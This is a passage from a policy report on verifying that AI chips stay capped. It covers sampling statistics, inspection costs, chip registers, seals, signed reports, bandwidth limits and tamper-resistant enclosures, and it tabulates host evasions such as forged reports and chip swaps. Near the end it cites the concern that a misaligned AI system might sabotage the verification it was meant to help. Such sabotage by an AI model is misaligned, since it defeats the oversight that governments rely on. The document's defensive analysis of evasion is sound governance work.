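A host might restore all eight chips in a server at once, because they work on the same job. The verifier would then learn little more from testing all eight than from testing one, so it should spread 300 tests over 300 randomly chosen servers.

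### False alarms

The number of correctly capped chips that fail by chance also grows with the sample size. With the pass mark set three standard deviations above the average, as in the earlier example, 0.135% of such chips fail. The chance of at least one failure in an honest host's sample is then a third for 300 chips and 87% for 1,500. Moving the mark to four standard deviations cuts these chances to about 1% and 5%.

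The likelihood that a failed chip has been restored depends on how common restored chips are. Suppose 1% of the chips are restored, the test always catches them, and the pass mark is at three standard deviations. Then about 88% of the chips that fail are restored. If only ten chips in 100,000 are restored, that figure falls to 7%. An honest host has no restored chips, so every failure there is a false alarm.

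An agreement should therefore treat a failure as a reason to examine the chip further, and specify the next steps in advance. Repeating the same test won't resolve the failure, because the differences between chips persist. The inspectors could instead retest the chip in their own server, under the same cooling as their reference chips. A chip that still runs too fast could go to a laboratory that both sides accept.

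A verifier that cared only about complete restorations could set the mark at twice the capped rate and expect practically no false alarms.

### Repeated rounds

If a host leaves its restored chips as they are, its risk of being caught grows with every round of testing. If 1% of the chips are restored and the test is perfect, testing 25 chips a month gives a 22% chance of detection after the first month and 95% after a year, or 300 tests.

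That may deter a host that expects to be punished, but it's slow. On average, the verifier needs 100 tests, or four months, to find its first restored chip. By then, a thousand restored H200s could have done more than three times the computation that the proposed limit allows for a training run.

Each round has to draw from all the chips, including those that passed before. If inspectors skipped chips that had passed so that they could eventually test every chip, the host would know which ones it could safely restore to full performance.

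### A complete list, fixed identities and a fair draw

The formula works only if every chip has the same chance of selection, and a chip missing from the list can't be selected. If a host declares 100,000 chips and leaves its 1,000 restored ones off the list, f is zero among the declared chips, so every chip tested will pass, however many are tested.

Manufacturers' records are a natural starting point for a register of chips, but they have gaps. Teter told the House committees that Nvidia doesn't know where all its export-controlled chips are (AsiaOne). Many go to companies that build servers, and Nvidia may not know who buys from those companies' customers. Nvidia has enrolled more than 100,000 chips in Fleet Intelligence, a tracking system, but Teter considers it poorly suited to the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. According to Tang and Tran, Nvidia's separate software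 for checking which country a chip is in appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips in early 2026.

Inspectors would have to build much of the register themselves by checking the racks, then compare it with production figures, sales records and the site's electricity use. Some of 100,000 chips will fail every month, so the register also needs a procedure for repairs. Each replacement should be tested and added to the register, and inspectors should keep or destroy the chip it replaced. Otherwise a host could report chips restored to full performance as broken and move them elsewhere.

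The chip tested must also be the one the verifier drew, because a host that could swap chips between the draw and the test would need very few spares to hide its violations. If 1% of a site's 100,000 chips have been restored, a draw of 300 will include only about three of those 1,000 chips, so ten correctly capped spares would nearly always be enough to replace them.

A serial number on a label offers little protection by itself against a chip being swapped. Signed identifiers and physical fingerprints are harder to copy, but a host could still relay a request for either one to another chip. The simplest safeguard is to leave no time for a swap. Inspectors already in the building can pick a chip at random, walk to its server, check the seal and stay with the chip until the test is over.

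The host must not choose the sample or learn it in advance. It may have its own objection to letting the verifier choose, since a rival state could use a supposedly random draw to visit the racks that interest its intelligence service. The two sides can draw together instead:

1. The host hands over the complete list and can't change it afterwards.
2. Each side picks a secret number and gives the other side a hash of it.
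3. Both reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
4. A program that both have examined adds the numbers together and uses the sum to draw the chips.

Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's. The side that reveals last could still withhold its number if it disliked the outcome, so the agreement should count that as a refused inspection.

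Under the export rule, the laboratory chooses the sample, but only from a batch that the exporter presents. The rule doesn't require a list of the individual chips tested, so an inspector who visited a Chinese data centre a year later might be unable to tell whether a particular H200 had been in the sample, or even in the batch.

### What a round would cost

No published prices exist for inspecting a data centre, so this estimate for 100,000 chips rests on assumptions. Each server holds eight chips. Ten pairs of inspectors work eight hours a day, and each inspector costs $150 an hour. Testing a server in its rack takes a pair one hour, including the restart with the verifier's software. Moving a chip to the verifier's server, testing it there and putting it back takes four hours, and leaves the host's server idle for a day. An idle chip costs its owner $2 an hour.

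| Kind of round | Hours of work per pair, added up | Working days | Labour | Idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 servers, in their racks | 300 | 4 | $90,000 | $5,000 |
| 300 chips, in the verifier's servers | 1,200 | 15 | $360,000 | $115,000 |
| 1,500 chips, in the verifier's servers | 6,000 | 75 | $1.8 million | $580,000 |
| All 12,500 servers, in their racks | 12,500 | 156 | $3.75 million | $200,000 |

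Ten test servers would add perhaps $3 million, and the verifier could reuse them. Doubling the handling time would double the labour.

These sums are small compared with the price of the chips. At $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators cost $3 billion, so even a round of testing 1,500 of them costs less than 0.1% of that. The sums are larger relative to what governments spend on enforcement. Mayer Brown expected the Bureau to receive at least $10 million in 2026 to enforce its restrictions on who uses advanced chips and for what. That amount would pay for about four such rounds at a single data centre.

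An export laboratory has an easier job, because the chips are not yet in service. If each chip took half an hour, ten benches could test 300 in two working days, so testing a proper sample of every large shipment would delay exports very little.

In a working data centre, time is a bigger obstacle than money. Inspectors should draw about 20 chips each day, as many as they can test before evening, because drawing all 300 on the first morning of a round of 15 working days would give the host up to three weeks to prepare the last of them. If 1% of the chips have been restored and the test is perfect, inspectors have an 18% chance of finding at least one restored chip each day and a 95% chance over the whole round. But in those three weeks, 1,000 restored H200s could do about six times as much further training of an existing model as the proposed limit allows.

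The verifier could save time by testing every chip at once. If it ran its own software on all 12,500 servers, a one-hour test would use 100,000 chip-hours, worth $200,000, and about 70 megawatt-hours of electricity. Every declared chip would be busy running its own test, so none could run another chip's test. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the host hadn't altered the software on its servers and had no undeclared chips available to do some of the work.

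## Which combination of checks gives the most assurance?

No single check can confirm everything a host claims about its chips, but a verifier can combine several so that one covers what another misses. The order matters because a benchmark is more informative once engineers know what the cap physically is, and a seal is useful only on a chip that has already passed.

### The inspection procedure in order

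The procedure starts with the host declaring every chip in a register. Inspectors then go through the racks and record the identifier in each chip's signed report, the number on its label and, if fingerprinting methods prove reliable, a physical fingerprint. The register gives the verifier a fixed list to sample from and makes swaps easier to notice, but it relies on the host having declared every chip.

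Labels alone are weak evidence. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), non-working replicas of servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment that had already gone to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of whoever meets them, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment works. Inspectors should also request a signed report from every chip they register, since a non-working replica can't produce one.

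Engineers should then physically examine the cap when it is imposed. If the cap is a fuse, they can watch the manufacturer blow it, then pick finished chips at random and take them apart to see whether the fuse cuts off the circuits. Thirty chips at $30,000 each would cost $900,000, plus the laboratory work. If one chip in ten lacked the cap, a sample of that size would include at least one of them 96% of the time. This step gives the verifier a reason to believe that the chip can't run faster, which no benchmark can provide. It assumes that the engineers understand the circuits, which is hard if the manufacturer keeps the design secret.

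For the benchmark, inspectors move a random sample of chips into their own isolated server, with their own driver, clock, power supply and cooling. They test every number format, the memory and the links. This finds caps that the manufacturer installed badly or forgot in one format, and caps that existed only in the host's software. The inspectors also record each chip's highest power draw, to compare with its draw in service. The benchmark assumes that the chip's firmware runs the test the same way it runs other work.

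In the same session, the inspectors request a signed report before and after the benchmark and send the test jobs over the encrypted connection tied to those reports. No other chip can answer, because the server is isolated. The verifier therefore knows which chip and which firmware produced the result. If a later report shows a different firmware hash, the verifier can require the host to explain the change. This assumes that the signing keys are still secret, the manufacturer is honest and the approved firmware enforces the cap.

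The inspectors then watch the chip go back into its rack, and they seal the server. A seal can reveal a swap or an attack on the fuses, but it has no effect on commands sent over the network. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but they think it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of the accelerators in a data centre unnoticed. For seals to be useful, somebody must keep checking them, and the agreement needs a procedure for repairs, which will break some seals every month.

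After that, the verifier requests signed reports at random times, tests random chips and leaves power meters running. It could also use Avellar and Grunewald's random return request, which requires the host to send back a particular chip at short notice. They rate this as highly effective for confirming where chips are. If used to check a cap, it would give the verifier's laboratory as much time as it liked with a chip the host hadn't chosen. Repeated checks limit how long a violation can last, provided the host can't restore the cap between the notice and the test. Return requests therefore work best for caps in the hardware.

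The capped firmware could also be designed to stop working unless the verifier regularly renewed a signed licence. A host that refused inspections would then lose the use of its chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such licences would take one to three years to develop for current chips. They think the licences alone would be very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state, and suggest adding security cameras.

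### Which evasions the procedure catches

In the table below, "detects" means the check would expose the evasion on a chip it examined. "Deters" means the host could still succeed, but only with more work or more risk. "Fails" means the check gives the same result with or without the evasion. Every row except the last assumes an honest manufacturer.

| Evasion | Register | Physical check of the cap | Benchmark in the verifier's server | Signed report in the same session | Seals | Repeated reports, random tests and power meters |
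|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time throttling | Fails | Detects | Deters | Deters | Fails | Deters |
| Forged report | Deters | Detects | Deters | Fails | Deters | Deters |
| Relayed report | Deters | Detects | Deters | Detects | Fails | Deters |
| Swapped chip | Detects | Fails | Fails | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Later reflashing | Fails | Deters | Fails | Fails | Deters | Detects, unless the host switches back first |
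| Manufacturer collusion | Fails | Detects, if the engineers find the right circuit | Fails | Fails | Fails | Deters |

The benchmark deters throttling but can't rule it out, because the firmware could still slow the chip down during the test. Engineers who inspect the circuits directly don't have to rely on a report that could be forged or relayed. But they see only a sample of chips on a single day, and the host might later remove any cap that isn't built into the hardware.

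The benchmark, signed report and seal work well together if the manufacturer is honest, and the physical check can then be brief. If the manufacturer is on the host's side, dishonest firmware can defeat both the benchmark and the report. Suppose three checks each miss a violation one time in five. If they fail independently, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all rely on the same firmware, and there is a one in five chance that it is dishonest, they can all miss the violation 20% of the time. An American verifier checking Huawei chips should therefore spend money on taking chips apart and metering their power before paying for more elaborate signed reports.

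### Limiting the network instead of the chip

A verifier that can't trust a chip can place the limit in equipment that is easier to inspect. Scher and Thiergart's proposal would do this by using slow connections between groups of 128 chips, which they call pods. It relies on gradients, which are as large as the model itself, being much larger than the text of questions and answers.

The paper's example is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion parameters. Its gradients take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a training step took 6.2 seconds, so a pod that shared all its gradients at every step would need to send and receive 131 gigabytes a second. By the paper's estimate, a pod answering questions would take in at most about 40,000 tokens a second, which is 85 kilobytes a second at 17 bits per token.

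Researchers can train models over slower links by compressing the gradients and exchanging them less often. Scher and Thiergart allow for a hundredfold reduction in communication from each method, then set the bandwidth limit about a hundred times lower still.

| Traffic for a pod of 128 H100s | Rate in one direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Training adapted to slow links | 13.1 MB/s |
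| Proposed limit (1 megabit a second) | 125 KB/s |
| Reading text questions | 85 KB/s |

Loading the model into a pod at the proposed limit would take about 75 days, so the network equipment would need a physical switch that occasionally allowed a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also exchange gradients over that connection, but nearly 28,000 training steps would pass between exchanges, and the longest gap Scher and Thiergart report from experiments is 500 steps.

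Inspectors would check the switch and the cables, with cameras watching between visits, and would not need access to the host's code or the chip's firmware. They would have to confirm that the approved equipment was no faster than allowed and that the pod had no hidden connection. An ordinary 5G phone can reach about 500 megabits a second, enough to be useful for distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals.

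The network limit does not restrict training inside a single pod. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, which 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach in about 23 days. Capping the chips at the H20's arithmetic rate would extend this to about 153 days. The network limit and chip cap are therefore more useful together than either is alone, and if the chip cap failed, the network limit would still keep the pods from combining.

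Scher and Thiergart acknowledge other weaknesses. Models that produce images or video need more bandwidth than models that produce text. If developers came to spend most of their computation on generating training data, much of that work could run inside separate pods. A state that left the agreement could easily replace the network equipment.

Proposals for AI agreements limit connections more often than arithmetic. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares, five restrict bandwidth or delay, while only two, both with Scher as an author, restrict arithmetic rate or precision.

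### Fixed sets

A fixed set is a group of chips that will connect only with one another. Scher and Thiergart based their network limits on this idea, which they credit to Kulp and colleagues (2024). Unlike those limits, a fixed set is enforced by the chips themselves, so nobody has to watch the cables.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest using encrypted links to restrict communication to a set of chips. Before exchanging data, two chips would prove their identities with their keys. If both belonged to the set, they would agree on a secret for encrypting the traffic. A chip outside the set could not read that traffic, so a host could not simply connect a thousand small groups to make one large cluster.

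The chips would also need a slow connection to everything outside the set, because a host might otherwise pass the data through its ordinary servers. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets together with bandwidth bottlenecks as possible conditions for selling chips abroad. Fixed sets depend on the same keys and firmware as a signed report, so they give less assurance than inspected network equipment to a verifier that distrusts the manufacturer, such as an American inspector of Chinese chips. They would suit an American exporter better.

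### A sealed enclosure with its own processor

Another proposal puts a second processor next to the accelerator and encloses both in a protective shell. Petrie and Aarne call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In their preferred design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the second processor, which can record, restrict or block it. The verifier then needs to know much less about the accelerator's circuits and firmware. Both governments could inspect the second processor's open design and would have to sign any update to it.

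The shell can be tamper-evident or tamper-responding. A tamper-evident shell shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit and the agreement can tolerate a delay before they find the breach. A tamper-responding shell has battery-powered sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires in its walls, that detect a breach even when the main power is off. It can then immediately erase its secret keys or destroy the accelerator, for instance by discharging capacitors through it. This would protect a cap even in a state that had left the agreement and expelled the inspectors.

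Petrie and Aarne also discuss a permanent fallback setting that would partly throttle the accelerator and that nobody could revoke. A host would be sure of keeping some use of its chips whatever the other side did. But fixing any security flaw later found in the setting would require the host's cooperation.

How well a flexHEG could enforce an arithmetic cap depends on where the second processor sits. The easiest part to replace on existing servers is the network card, which can monitor the traffic between servers but not the multiplications inside a chip. The card could also sample the accelerator's memory and recalculate some of the results, but those readings pass through components that the host might have altered. A processor closer to the die could monitor more, but it would have to handle about 3 terabytes a second on an H100, compared with 128 gigabytes a second on the connection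 to the server. A retrofitted flexHEG would therefore be better at limiting links than arithmetic.

The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a chip such as Nvidia's B200 without leaving an opening for tools. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of four devices on sale with the highest rating under the US standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. They think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device. If opening each enclosure took a skilled team a month, a host with 100,000 chips would restore few of them, but if it took an hour, the enclosures would offer little protection.

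### How long the new designs would take

| Design | Scher and Thiergart | Petrie and Aarne |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in network equipment | Under 2 years | No estimate |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 1–5 years | 1–3 years |
| Second processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1–3 years | 2–4 years |
| The same functions built into new chips | 2–5 years | 3.7–7.9 years |

The estimates in the last row include the time for new chips to replace old ones. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and they have little confidence in most of their figures. Both sets of estimates count from the start of serious work. In April 2026, Ansari classed chip-level metering as still needing research and development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* recommends pursuing fixed sets and licences in the meantime, because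 flexHEGs are still conceptual.

### Can the chip check itself?

Authors disagree about how far verification can eventually move into the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute (2025)* proposes spreading thousands of different security blocks across an accelerator, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them to regain its full use. Ansari describes a version with 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. If such a design worked, it could enforce a limit in every chip at once without requiring foreign inspectors to enter data centres. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error of any method they consider.

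Others would rely on people and equipment outside the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten start from monitored facilities with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, then add on-chip features. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. They are cautious about on-chip mechanisms mainly because a state can take a chip into its own laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues agree that these mechanisms may have to withstand such attackers, and treat this as an open research problem.

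Inspectors and cameras have weaknesses too. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and remote video inspections as only moderately effective, partly because a host could use AI to generate a false video feed. A rival's inspectors could also be spies. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both on-chip features and external sensors until the technology improves substantially. Of the methods they describe, those that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, are closest to ready.

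The case for inspectors is much stronger for existing chips, because nobody can add thousands of security blocks to an H200 that is already in a rack. Future chips with these blocks built in could reduce the need for inspectors, but only if the verifier can confirm that the manufacturer built the blocks as designed. External sensors can't show how fast a chip could run, so a procedure for today's chips relies heavily on the physical check and the network limit.

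Ansari's standard, that an inspector should be able to see tampering, follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A host that wants to stay in an agreement has to avoid discovery every time, so even imperfect checks can deter it. Such checks are much less likely to deter a host that is ready to break the agreement openly.

### What more capable AI would change

Scher and Thiergart warn that AI could overwhelm verification methods designed for human opponents. They cite a security study that equates today's most serious attacks with about 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They suggest that a state with AI systems as good as human experts might put the equivalent of 100,000 such workers on one operation. The AI systems could search firmware for a command that lifts a cap, or look for a way to extract keys, much faster than people can. Meanwhile,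 the hardware under attack would stay the same for years.

They also expected that even well-trusted cryptography might become vulnerable. That concern became more concrete in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses they had found while testing unreleased AI models.

Defenders can also use the same AI systems. Before approving a firmware version, a verifier could have AI search it for flaws and perhaps help prove mathematically that no sequence of commands raises the clock limit. Proofs are easier for small, simple components. *RAND's Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends such components, with formal methods for the most critical ones, and concludes that these centres can be built today with proven technology.

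Whether AI helps the verifier more than the host depends partly on who can read the code. If the firmware is closed, the manufacturer can search its source code but the verifier can't, which is worst for the verifier when the manufacturer is on the host's side. It also depends on whether anyone can repair the code, which is impossible if it is in read-only memory. A proof about code doesn't cover physical attacks like the one that changed the fuses on the CMP 170HX mining card. Scher and Thiergart add that a misaligned AI system, one with aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage the verification it was meant to help.

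The safest response is to depend less on complicated electronics, because AI could find a new command for changing a chip's clock speed, but no command can add a missing memory stack or speed up a slow cable. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can now design methods that would withstand superintelligent AI.

### Compared with destruction or storage

Even the full procedure gives less assurance than keeping the chips switched off in storage, which in turn gives less than destroying them. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require such storage where monitoring can't provide assurance, with continuous checks that the hardware stays off. Those checks are simple because the power reading should be zero. If a host secretly switched on 1,000 stored H200s at 700 watts each, the meter would show 0.7 megawatts, whereas 1,000 restored chips among 100,000 working ones would change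 a total of tens of megawatts by perhaps 1 or 2%. However, a host that seized the stored chips could use them at full speed at once, while a cap in the hardware would still limit their speed. A state could reduce the verifier's work by capping only the chips it needs for permitted work and storing the rest.
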